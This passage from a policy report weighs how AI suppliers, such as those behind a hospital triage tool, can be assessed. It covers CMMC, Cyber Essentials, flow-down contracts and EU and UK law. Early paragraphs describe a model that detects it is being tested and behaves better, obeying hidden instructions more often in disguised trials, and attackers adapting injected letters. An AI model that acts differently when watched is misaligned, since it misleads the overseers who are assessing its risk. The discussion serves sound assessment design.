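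The model may also change between assessments. ETSI recommends that developers help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering versioned access, which lets a customer keep using a particular version. An assessor without such access can look for an update by repeating some questions at the end of the assessment, much like the nightly test with 200 invented patient notes.

ETSI (2026) has published a method for automated, continuing assessment of AI systems. The hospital can use more frequent tests to check the current model, but nobody can recheck a disputed result from last March unless the developer has kept the version that produced it. A contract could therefore require the developer to archive every version until the period for appeals has ended.

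Another difficulty is that attackers adapt. If an assessor uses a published list of 300 letters, the model company can train its model to resist those letters, but a real attacker whose letter fails will write a different one. Human testers can adapt too, but even if a control specifies their working hours and what they know about the system, the result depends on their skill. To measure that skill, regulators could have each team attack a practice system with ten planted weaknesses. If one team finds nine and another finds four, the hospital should give more weight to a clean report from the first. This only measures skill at finding the kinds of weakness that somebody knew how to plant.

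A capable model may also detect that it is being tested, for example from a referral for a "Mr Test Patient", and behave better than usual. The assessor can disguise a test by using realistic notes, ordinary accounts and normal working hours, then compare the results with those of an undisguised test. If the model obeys hidden instructions in 1% of undisguised trials and 6% of disguised ones, the undisguised test underestimated the problem. If the rates match, the model may still have detected both tests, in which case two assessors would agree on the wrong result.

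Controls outside the model, such as limits on the tool's permissions, avoid most of these problems because they work the same way whether or not the model recognises a test. Lawmakers who want repeatable controls should therefore start with permissions, signatures and logs, and use tests of the model's behaviour to estimate the remaining risk.

### Whether testable rules invite gaming

A supplier that knows the test can prepare for it without becoming more secure. In an extreme case, the integrator could write a loader that recognises the assessor's three files and refuses only those. More often, a supplier would spend its money on controls with a pass rule and neglect everything else. Assessors may also stop looking for problems that aren't on their list.

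The UK has tried an approach that leaves more room for judgement. *Cyber Resilience Testing*, a series of blog posts on the country's Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, describes them as providing risk-based assurance rather than pass/fail certification. The first products had completed their assessments by early 2026. A buyer with a security team can learn more from a report on a product's risks than from a certificate. But a hospital without such a team may not know how to use the report, and a regulator would find it hard to base a fine on it.

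Suppliers can game vague rules too, and usually more easily than precise ones. A supplier can answer a demand for "proportionate protections" with a well-written policy, whereas cheating on the loader test takes deliberate programming that an engineer might report. The assessor can make such cheating harder by choosing the machine, the model and the altered byte on the day. A precise rule can still leave the choice of technology open. The loader test requires a result, which the integrator can achieve with any software.

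The objection is stronger for questions that no list of tests can answer. An assessor might think the triage tool should never have had access to the hospital's messaging system, even if every permission matches the contract. The assessor should be able to say so, but should have to describe the attack, the evidence and the likely harm. A second assessor could then review a random sample of these judgements.

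The law could also attach different consequences to the two kinds of finding. A supplier that fails a repeatable test could lose its certificate until it fixes the fault. A supplier that receives an adverse judgement could instead have 30 days to respond and face a penalty only if it misses the deadline. This would give the supplier some protection from one assessor's eccentric opinion without hiding the concern from buyers.

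Judgements can also lead to new tests. If an assessor had questioned TanStack's shared cache before the attack, standards writers could have turned the concern into a rule that no outside code proposal may write to files used in a release. Someone has to collect assessors' comments and revise the standard regularly, and suppliers need time to adjust to each revision.

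## What existing certification programmes show about findings, cost and capacity

Even well-written controls help only if enough people can check them at a price suppliers can afford. CMMC, the US defence department's certification programme, is the most ambitious attempt so far to check a whole industry's suppliers against a detailed standard. It covers general information security rather than AI specifically, and the department suspended it before outside assessments became compulsory for most of the contractors that would have needed them. It therefore provides better evidence about the faults of self-assessment and the likely cost of outside assessments than about how well those assessments work.

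### From self-attestation to CMMC

Defence contractors that handled sensitive government information had to meet NIST SP 800-171 by 31 December 2017, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the US Department of Defense's team of assessors. The department mostly relied on the contractors' own statements that they had complied.

In 2019 the US Department of Defense's inspector general audited nine contractors. PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement* lists some of the faults found, including failures to scan networks for weaknesses and to fix serious ones. That November the department introduced a common scoring method, which awards 110 points for full compliance. Each score also gets a confidence rating, which is lowest for self-assessments.

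Congress then ordered the Department of Defense to create a consistent security framework for its contractors, and the department established CMMC in 2020. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the slow progress that followed. Contractors complained that the first version was too complicated and expensive, so the department announced a simpler one in November 2021. Three years later it issued the main regulation, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, almost six years after Congress gave the order.

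The programme has three levels, which depend on the information that a contractor handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | 110 | An independent organisation if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise the contractor, every three years |
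| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | 134 | DIBCAC, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also confirm each year that it still complies.

If a military hospital bought the triage tool, the hospital's patient records would probably count as CUI, but GAO does not list them among the defence-related categories, such as technical data and information about naval nuclear propulsion. The integrator might therefore have been allowed to assess itself even with CMMC fully in force.

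### What the department suspended

The second phase of CMMC was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have made independent assessments compulsory at Level 2, but the department suspended it on 13 July. Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, lists the department's reasons as high costs, a severe shortage of assessors and a complicated timetable. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the paperwork was driving small businesses away from defence work, according to Air University, a US Air Force institution.

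Officials can no longer require the independent assessments at Level 2 or the government assessments at Level 3, and they must remove them from current contracts. But contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report cyber incidents and follow the rules on cloud services. The Department of War kept the self-assessments and annual confirmations, and government inspections and the False Claims Act still apply. A contractor at Level 2 can leave some requirements unfinished if it has a plan to complete them within 180 days.

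### The review and the responses to it

The department gave a task force 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the task force's members come from several defence offices, the White House and the Small Business Administration (SBA). Davies declined to name them. The SBA also supplied the main evidence against CMMC, the cost estimates that the department cited when it suspended the programme.

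The task force asked contractors seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy has published. They cover the most expensive burdens, the controls that reduce risk most, the difficulties of self-assessment and possible reforms. The task force did not ask how often an outside assessor finds a fault that the contractor missed.

Harper reported in September that more than 1,100 responses had arrived, with over 10,000 pages of documents. Davies said more than half the respondents supported the pause. They were not a representative sample, because companies that found CMMC painful had the most reason to respond, and some responses came from groups of companies. Contractors also complained that the department labels CUI inconsistently, so they cannot always tell which information the rules cover.

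Some respondents wanted to keep the checks but change how they work. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* supports the pause and agrees that the model does not scale to more than 100,000 companies. Redspin helps companies with assessments and makes money from the programme, so its concession carries some weight. In *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, Cummings (2026) asked on behalf of universities for more flexible requirements and more access to the department's experts.

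The Cyber AB, the private body that authorises CMMC's assessment organisations, defended the programme. It called a market of private assessors "the converse of bureaucracy" but accepted that the department should cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules. The Cyber AB would lose much of its purpose without independent assessments. Its argument is also about who supplies the assessors, and a contractor may find the paperwork just as heavy when a private firm asks for it. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, was firmer, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

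By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of early December, the department does not seem to have announced a replacement for the suspended assessments.

### Whether outsiders found what suppliers missed

The best evidence comes from about 300 assessments that DIBCAC carried out over several years. Only 25% of companies met all 110 requirements, a department official told Federal News Network. The rest fell short of a standard that their contracts already required.

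If DIBCAC had chosen those companies at random, the true share of compliant contractors would probably lie between 20% and 30%. But it may have chosen companies that worried it or that held important contracts, and either would make the result unrepresentative. The 25% figure also doesn't show whether the other companies missed one requirement or 60.

A second inspector general's report, from 2023, draws on five Justice Department investigations into contractors' security. Crusius (2023) writes in *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* that the self-certifications in all five cases were inaccurate. Investigators tend to open a case when they already suspect something, so these cases don't show how common inaccurate scores are among contractors. The LOGZONE case, with its 280-point gap, has the same limitation.

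As far as is known, the government has not published a comparison of each company's own score with an assessor's score for a random sample of companies. It already has much of the data, because contractors post their scores in a department database and DIBCAC uses the same scale. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the typical self-assessment is too high by ten points or by 100.

Two surveys from August 2026 provide weaker evidence. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) attributes them to Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell products or services to contractors that need to comply. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Kiteworks found that 96% of respondents were confident their score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file. At least 36% were therefore confident without a current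 score on file.

CyberSheath's survey of 302 contractors gave a different figure for confidence, 65%, and found that 63% of those that had been assessed passed the first time (MeriTalk reported both results). More than a third did not, although companies that sign up for an assessment have usually prepared for it. This suggests that assessors find faults even in companies that expect to pass, but the contractors reported their own results, and some may have failed because of missing documents rather than weak security.

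The average self-assessed score in CyberSheath's surveys rose from -12 in 2024 to +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Contractors may have improved their security because they expected compulsory assessments. They may also have become better at scoring themselves, or CyberSheath may have surveyed different kinds of company each year.

Even the 2026 average is 59 points short of full compliance, and only 63% of contractors said they used multifactor authentication, which SP 800-171 requires. Many contractors therefore admit they do not comply. Before CMMC, contractors had to post a score, but a low score did not automatically disqualify them. Outside assessors can expose suppliers that overstate their security, but the department could have acted on honestly reported low scores without them.

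None of this shows that certified contractors suffer fewer break-ins. The programme ran for only eight months before the suspension, and independent assessments had not yet become routine.

### Why the cost estimates differ so much

The SBA's estimate of about $593,800 for a small firm and a vendor's estimate of $30,000 to $50,000 measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | The source's interest |
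|---|---|---|
| $593,800 | Compliance costs per certification for a small firm that needs outside assessment | The SBA speaks for small firms and sits on the task force |
| $388,600 | Compliance costs for a small firm that can assess itself | The same |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | The outside assessment alone, as quoted by a compliance vendor | A vendor sells more if certification looks affordable |
| $4,042 to $117,768 | The department's 2021 estimates for assessments, depending on the type | The department wanted to show that its simpler version was affordable |
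| $155,204 a year | Contractors' average spending on cybersecurity in the CyberSheath survey | CyberSheath sells compliance services |

Firms that assess themselves pay no outside assessor, so the SBA's figure of $388,600 for these firms must cover other things, such as equipment, software, consultants and staff time. If firms that need outside certification are otherwise alike, certification adds $205,200, or about 35% of their $593,800 total.

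That is still at least four times the vendor's estimate for the assessment. The difference may cover consultants, practice assessments and the time employees spend gathering evidence. The firms may also differ, because a firm that needs an outside assessor handles more sensitive information and may have more systems to protect. Regulatory Oversight describes the SBA's figures as what costs "can reach", not as averages.

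The survey figure covers one year, while a Level 2 certificate lasts three. Three years at $155,204 is $465,612, which falls between the SBA's two estimates. This could be a coincidence, since the survey covers all of a contractor's cybersecurity spending and includes larger firms.

A bigger question is how much of this spending CMMC causes, because contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017. A company that already complied would pay for preparation and the assessment, while one that did not would also have to pay for the security it had promised years earlier. The cost of preparation and assessment is a fair objection to independent assessment, but the cost of the promised security is an objection to the standard itself.

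This distinction does not help a small company that cannot afford either expense, or the department, which loses a supplier if the company leaves the defence market. But a government that wants to keep such companies could pay for their security improvements, or reduce the requirements, and still require the outside check.

The price of an assessment might also fall if the shortage of assessment organisations eases. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that this shortage raises prices. The coalition represents companies that would pay the fees, but its explanation is plausible because assessors with long waiting lists have little reason to offer discounts.

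### Whether there were enough assessors

GAO counted 92 authorised CMMC assessment organisations in December 2025, which could draw on 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team. Another 28 organisations were going through the approval process. News reports sometimes confuse the organisations with the assessors. For example, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who want thousands of assessors instead of "around 100".

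One estimate is that there are 255 assessment teams. Its basis is unclear, but it is plausible given GAO's numbers. If every team needs a qualified leader, there could have been at most 290 teams in December 2025, with about two assessors each. The real number was probably lower because some assessors work part-time or have other duties.

If 80,000 firms need an assessment every three years, which is a common estimate, the 255 teams would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year, or 105 each. Each team would have to finish one every two and a half working days, including time for reading documents, visiting sites and writing reports.

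The number of teams needed depends mostly on how long an assessment takes. The table assumes that a team works 50 weeks a year and does one assessment at a time.

| Firms that need assessment | Assessments a year | Teams needed at one week each | Teams needed at two weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 26,667 | 534 | 1,067 |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 667 | 1,334 |

Even under the most favourable assumptions, the programme would need twice the estimated 255 teams. At two weeks per assessment and two or three assessors per team, it would need more than 2,000 assessors, which fits the experts' call for thousands. The department was therefore right that it had a capacity problem.

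Demand for assessments would have grown gradually, because the department planned to introduce CMMC over three years and a company would have needed a certificate only when it wanted a contract that required one. In the meantime, the prospect of steady work could have drawn more people into becoming assessors. DefenseScoop reported that contractors were hurrying to get assessed before the suspension. Now assessors have less work, and some may leave the profession, which would make it harder to restart the programme.

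GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors because officials considered a shortage outside their control. The officials intended to waive the requirement for some contracts if necessary. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose, and the department agreed to plan for such risks. The department suspended the second phase four months later.

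Approving assessors faster could lower their quality. An organisation that wants to assess others must first pass a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC, which is a sensible safeguard but takes time. The inspector general concluded in a 2025 audit that the department had not effectively applied its procedures for checking these organisations, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). A contractor could therefore pay for an assessment from an organisation that should not have been approved.

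Random inspections would make better use of the available people. If each inspection took two weeks, 255 teams could inspect 6,375 companies a year, about 8% of 80,000. A company would then have about a 22% chance of being inspected at least once in three years (1 − 0.92^3). On the assumptions of the earlier example, that would deter the integrator, whose threshold was 15%.

### Cyber Essentials

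The UK has a simpler scheme, Cyber Essentials, which the government launched in 2014. It covers five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware. An organisation must renew its certificate every year. The scheme is voluntary for most companies, although some government contracts require it.

At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its own security, a senior person signs it, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. The reviewer can spot an inconsistent or clearly inadequate answer, but would probably not catch a convincing lie. The smallest organisations pay a few hundred pounds for this level. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

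The low price and short list of controls have allowed Cyber Essentials to issue tens of thousands of certificates a year. The comparison with CMMC is imperfect, because Cyber Essentials aims to stop common attacks, while CMMC aims to protect military information from more capable enemies. But it shows that a government can make outside checks widespread if it accepts that each check will cover less.

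The UK government has said that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This figure is more useful than a count of completed forms because it concerns actual losses. But it does not show that certification prevents 92% of losses, since organisations choose whether to apply.

Suppose careful companies have a 0.2% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 2.5% chance. If all the careful companies get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified companies will make 92% fewer claims than uncertified ones, even if the certificate changes nothing. If instead 90% of certified companies and 30% of the others are careful, the certified group will still make 76% fewer claims.

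Certified companies may also differ from uncertified ones in size, industry or insurance terms. Some small organisations receive insurance with their certification and may forget to claim on it. On the other hand, some uncertified companies have the same controls, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. The scheme probably does prevent some attacks, since criminals often exploit missing updates and weak accounts, but the insurance figure does not measure how many.

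An experiment could give a better answer. The government could invite small companies to apply for free certification, offer it to a random half of the applicants, and compare the two groups' losses a year later. If 2% of companies normally make a claim each year and certification halves that rate, an experiment with about 2,300 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that all the chosen companies get certified and none of the others do.

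### What the programmes mean for AI suppliers

A government pilot of AI supplier assessments should record the assessor's fee, the cost of preparation and the cost of new controls separately. For the small data company with yearly revenue of $1 million, an assessment that costs $40,000 every three years would take 1.3% of revenue. If the full cost of certification is closer to the SBA's extra $205,200 over the same three years, it would take 6.8%, and the difference could decide whether the company stays in business.

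CMMC's levels would need to change too. They depend on how sensitive the supplier's information is, which makes sense for protecting military documents. But tampering with the triage tool's model could harm patients even if no records leaked. Davies similarly argued that CMMC protects factories' data but does not address how to keep a production line running during an attack. For AI suppliers, the level of assessment should also depend on what happens if the system gives wrong answers or stops working.

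Updating the requirements could be harder for AI. CMMC still uses an old edition of NIST's requirements, and the bodies that train its assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to revise their courses and exams after the department changes its rules. A year is a long time in AI, so a law should put lasting requirements, such as signed model files, in the main standard and list the attacks to test in a separate document that officials can revise quickly.

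The shortage of people may be less severe if the government starts with fewer suppliers. If each assessment took a team two weeks, assessing 3,000 AI suppliers every year would require 120 teams, while inspecting one in six at random would require 20. These teams would need skills that most CMMC assessors lack, such as testing a model for hidden instructions, so the government could not simply hire the assessors who lost work in July.

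Many AI suppliers also depend on the same few cloud and model companies. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to defence contractors, proposes that DIBCAC centrally review outside assessments of cloud services twice a year. It says a provider now has to send its full security file to thousands of customers. PreVeil would benefit from easier approval of cloud products, but the idea is sound. Central reviews of the main model companies would leave assessors more time for the integrators.

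A new programme should also collect evidence that CMMC lacks on how suppliers' own scores compare with assessors' scores. Every supplier could submit its score before learning whether an assessor will visit, and the government could then publish the differences without naming the suppliers. By assessing 300 suppliers chosen at random, it could estimate to within about six percentage points the share that overstate their security. If that share is small, self-assessment with occasional inspections would probably be enough for most suppliers.

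## Reaching subcontractors and open-source components

The hospital could assess the integrator perfectly and still know little about the integrator's own suppliers. If the triage tool depends on 30 suppliers in all, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious compromise in any year, the chance of at least one that year is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). Halving every supplier's risk to 1% lowers it to about 26% (1 − 0.99^30).

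Halving the integrator's risk alone lowers the figure only from 45.5% to 44.9%, and eliminating that risk lowers it only to 44.3%. The figure overstates the danger to the hospital, because many compromises never reach a supplier's customers. If one in ten does, the yearly chance that a compromise reaches the hospital is about 6%. The calculation also assumes that all 30 suppliers are equally dangerous, although the integrator holds passwords to the patient records and can limit what the others reach. The integrator therefore deserves the closest check, but the hospital still needs evidence about the rest.

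### When suppliers share a supplier

Many of the 30 suppliers probably rent from the same cloud or model company, or install the same packages. Suppose all of them use one cloud provider, and half of each supplier's 2% risk comes from a break-in there that would compromise all of them. The chance of at least one compromise falls to about 27%, but the chance that ten or more suppliers are compromised in the same year rises from about one in five billion to about one in 100.

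Assessing the other suppliers does not reduce that one-in-100 risk, but halving the cloud provider's risk halves it. The hospital cannot tell from 30 separate certificates that its suppliers share a provider, so it also needs to know who their suppliers are.

The Conservative MP Alison Griffiths described the same problem in industrial equipment during a February debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026). Electricity substations, railway signals and factories often run on identical devices from a few manufacturers. A single flaw could therefore disrupt several industries even if every operator had met its legal duties. Manufacturers sell through integrators and distributors, so they may not know where their devices end up and can't easily warn everyone affected.

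### Passing requirements down by contract

Flow-down is meant to bind the model company and the cloud provider to security terms through the hospital's contract with the integrator. That contract might require the integrator to report break-ins within 24 hours, let an assessor test its controls, and pass both terms down the supply chain. Similarly, CMMC requires a contractor to pass the security requirements on to subcontractors that will handle the protected information.

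Buyers can use flow-down terms without waiting for a new law, but suppliers may fail to pass them on. If 80% of suppliers at each tier pass a term on properly, it reaches only 51% of suppliers three tiers down (0.8^3). The hospital may never notice, because it doesn't see contracts between other companies, and it generally can't enforce those contracts unless they give it that right.

Flow-down works worst with the most powerful suppliers. Suppose the integrator pays a model company $50,000 a year and asks for a right to audit it. The model company has $5 billion in yearly revenue and offers its standard terms, which thousands of customers have already accepted. If the integrator refuses those terms, the model company loses 0.001% of its revenue.

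The integrator can then turn down the hospital, find a smaller model company, or sign the hospital's terms knowing that it can't meet them. If it signs, the hospital could sue the integrator but would be no more secure. The hospital would do better to accept whatever independent evidence the model company already provides and have the integrator restrict what the model can access.

The UK government has promised regulations on how essential services manage supply-chain risk, with measures such as contract terms, security checks or continuity plans. A duty on the hospital gives it a reason to ask for better terms but gives the model company little reason to agree. The law can change that by putting duties on the supplier as well, or by making the terms compulsory for a whole industry, so that a supplier that refuses them loses a market rather than one customer.

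### Component checks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer of a finished product to exercise due diligence when it builds in other people's components, including free open-source ones, so that they do not weaken the product's security. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it writes. The due diligence duty applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and serious incidents since 11 September 2026, the date given in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

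This duty applies even if a supplier doesn't cooperate. A manufacturer can check whether a component still receives updates, look up its known flaws and run its own tests. If the manufacturer still isn't satisfied that the component is safe, it should leave the component out.

The act does not specify how much checking is enough. The Commission adopted guidance on 27 July 2026 that includes advice on integrating components, but the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), notes that the guidance is not legally binding. According to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the March draft appeared to say that a risk assessment should cover how the manufacturer handles third-party and open-source components. An assessor could therefore pick ten components at random and ask what the manufacturer checked before using each one and before each update.

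These rules would not apply to the triage tool if it counts as a medical device, since medical devices are one of the act's few exceptions (Steptoe, *CRA Countdown*, 2026).

### Written terms under Article 25 of the AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act is closer to compulsory flow-down. It applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, which in the example is the integrator, and to anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process used in the system. The two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the act. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, names AI models. A report by the think tank CERRE, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), describes the article's "components" as including models, so the new wording is mostly a clarification.

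The duty binds both sides, so the model company can't refuse to make an agreement. But the integrator and the model company may disagree about what help is "necessary". The integrator may want a day's warning before the model's weights change, while the model company may think a notice on its website is enough. The stronger party will probably win unless a regulator sets minimum terms, and the act only lets the Commission's AI Office recommend voluntary ones. The act also doesn't name datasets in this list, so the data company could dispute whether the article covers its records.

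The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it a few days beforehand. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Act lists emergency triage among the stand-alone uses. If the hospital's tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the integrator has until the August 2028 date.

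The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, also allows the Commission to limit Article 25 for some regulated products if the rules for those products protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify any such limits by 2 August 2027. Until it does, the maker of an AI medical device can't be sure how much of Article 25 will apply.

### How DORA supervises banks' technology suppliers

Contracts and component checks are a poor way to control a cloud provider on which a whole industry depends. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, adds direct supervision of such providers. It also requires a bank to keep a register of its technology suppliers and to include rights of inspection and audit in its contracts for important functions. This improves the bank's bargaining position, because a cloud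 provider that refused these rights would lose that kind of work from every bank in the EU.

Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that many financial companies rely on and could not easily replace. In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 of these critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. For each supplier, one authority takes the lead and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to how the supplier uses subcontractors. The suppliers pay fees to cover this supervision.

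DORA gives the authorities more power to obtain information than to force changes. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But it can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the supplier's service. They may hesitate if the banks have no alternative supplier.

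DORA does not cover hospitals, but a hospital would benefit if its cloud provider fixed a weakness that the supervisors had found on behalf of banks.

### The UK's plan for critical suppliers

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would allow direct supervision of suppliers to other essential services, including health care. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the bill again on 7 December.

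Ministers justify the power by citing the June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for London hospitals. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* reports that the attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations and cost the company an estimated £32.7 million. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, told the bill committee that one death had been attributed to a long wait for blood test results.

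Under the bill, a regulator could designate a supplier as critical if it provides goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on computer networks to do so. An incident at the supplier would also have to be capable of causing disruption that significantly affects the economy or daily life. Before deciding, the regulator would have to consult the supplier and consider whether customers could realistically switch and whether other rules already deal with the risk. The supplier could appeal to a tribunal.

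The requirement of direct supply excludes some of the companies behind the triage tool.

| Supplier | Could a regulator designate it? |
|---|---|
| Integrator | Possibly, unless it is already regulated as a managed service provider (a company that runs customers' computer systems) |
| Cloud provider | Probably not, because existing rules already regulate large cloud services |
| Model company | Only if it sells directly to the hospital or another regulated organisation |
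| Data company | Unlikely, because the tool would keep running without it |
| Volunteer who publishes a package | Unlikely, because the volunteer has no supply arrangement with anyone |

The model company's position therefore depends on the integrator's legal status. If the integrator is a regulated managed service provider, the model company supplies a regulated organisation and could qualify, even though it has no contract with the hospital.

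Spencer objected that almost every company uses computers, that a hospital would also stop functioning without its cleaners or taxis, and that companies might refuse to work for hospitals for fear of designation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that a supplier would have to meet every condition to be designated, and that very few would.

The reply makes mass designation seem unlikely, but suppliers still cannot plan for the costs because ministers will set the security duties in later regulations. Another MP, Lincoln Jopp, pointed out that the government's impact assessment contained no estimate of how many small companies would be affected or what they would pay. The government has promised only that the duties will be no stricter than those on the organisations already regulated.

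The law firm Clifford Chance says in *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) that the UK plan goes further than the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 because it would regulate critical suppliers directly. But the UK plan would not automatically reveal which suppliers many organisations share. Narayan said that future rules would require regulated organisations to give regulators their supply-chain risk assessments, which would help identify shared suppliers if the assessments named companies further down the supply chain.

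An amendment recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) proposed another remedy, limiting how many customers in a sector one managed service provider may serve. This would contain the damage from a failure at one provider, but it would achieve much less if all the providers rented servers from the same cloud company.

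### Who answers for open-source code

A volunteer usually publishes a package under a licence that disclaims any warranty. An integrator can download the package without the volunteer's knowledge, so the integrator has no contract through which to impose security requirements. If a law made the volunteer pay $40,000 for an assessment, the volunteer would probably stop maintaining the package. Products that already contained the code would keep running it, with nobody to fix new flaws.

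The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this by basing duties on each party's commercial role. It sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use.

| Role | Duties under the act |
|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes code without a commercial purpose | None |
| Steward | A documented security policy, cooperation with authorities, and reports of some flaws and incidents, but no fines |
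| Company that sells open-source software | The full duties of a manufacturer |
| Company that builds free code into a product it sells | The full duties for its product, including due diligence on the free code |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Donations don't normally make a project commercial, but they can if only donors receive the updates, according to Sorena's *Open source software*, a compliance vendor's guide that cites the act and the draft guidance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the final version for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support from becoming stewards. A company that lends a project an engineer for two days a month might withdraw the engineer to avoid becoming a steward, which would leave the project less secure.

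When volunteers give code away, the duty therefore falls on the manufacturer that uses it. This is reasonable because the manufacturer chose the component and earns money from the product. But if the hospital's own staff download a package for internal use, no manufacturer is involved, so the hospital has to check the package itself.

Anyone can inspect open-source code without permission, and often the release process too, including the workflows that let the attacker into TanStack. But reviewing 300 packages for four hours each would take 1,200 hours, or about eight months for one person, and the packages keep changing. If 100 manufacturers that use the same packages shared the reviews, each would contribute only 12 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes that attest to the security of open-source software. Manufacturers could pay for these checks,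 so volunteers would not have to bear the cost.

### Open-source AI models

The duty to agree on written terms in Article 25 of the AI Act does not apply to people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under an open-source licence. Recital 89 of the Act encourages these developers to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short descriptions of a model or dataset. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this exemption as one of four for open source.

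The small model that finds similar past cases for the triage tool would probably be exempt if it has an open-source licence. If the integrator also downloaded a general-purpose language model, it would need written terms with a developer that may never have heard of it. The model's licence might serve as the agreement, but a standard licence is unlikely to include a commitment to provide technical help. In both cases, the integrator must make the whole tool comply with the act, even without help from the developers of its parts.

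### Duplicate audits and shared reports

Flow-down can multiply audits. If 20 integrators each serve ten hospitals, and every hospital writes its own security terms, a cloud provider that serves all 20 integrators could receive 200 versions of roughly the same requirement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that cloud services may also face overlapping duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of important organisations. Under the UK bill, two regulators could designate the same supplier and each issue its own notice, although they would have to coordinate.

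A shared assessment report would reduce the repetition, and many technology companies already provide one in an American format called SOC 2. DORA's detailed rules let banks use a supplier's own audit reports and certificates, or audit the supplier jointly with other banks. For important functions, though, a bank can't rely indefinitely on the supplier's documents alone.

A hospital that receives a shared report should first check what the report excludes. A SOC 2 report may exclude the audited company's suppliers, and it may assume that customers operate certain controls themselves. If the model company's report excludes its cloud provider, and the cloud provider's report excludes the company that runs its building, the hospital could have two clean reports but no evidence about who has physical access to the servers.

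The European Commission has proposed a broader remedy in the Cybersecurity Act 2, which would let a company use a certificate of its overall security to show that it complies with NIS2 and other EU laws. Suppliers may have to wait years for it, because the Commission intends to request the certification scheme only after the new law takes effect, and Clifford Chance reports complaints that only one in five requested schemes has come into force. A certificate for the whole company would also not replace tests of the triage tool.

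### Confidentiality between tiers

Suppliers have good reasons not to share everything. A full assessment report could help attackers, and the integrator may not want to name its data company in case the hospital buys from that company directly. The integrator's assessor could instead read the other suppliers' full reports under a confidentiality agreement, then tell the hospital which requirements the reports cover, which serious faults remain open and when the evidence expires. A regulator could hold the suppliers' names in confidence and use them to look for shared dependencies.

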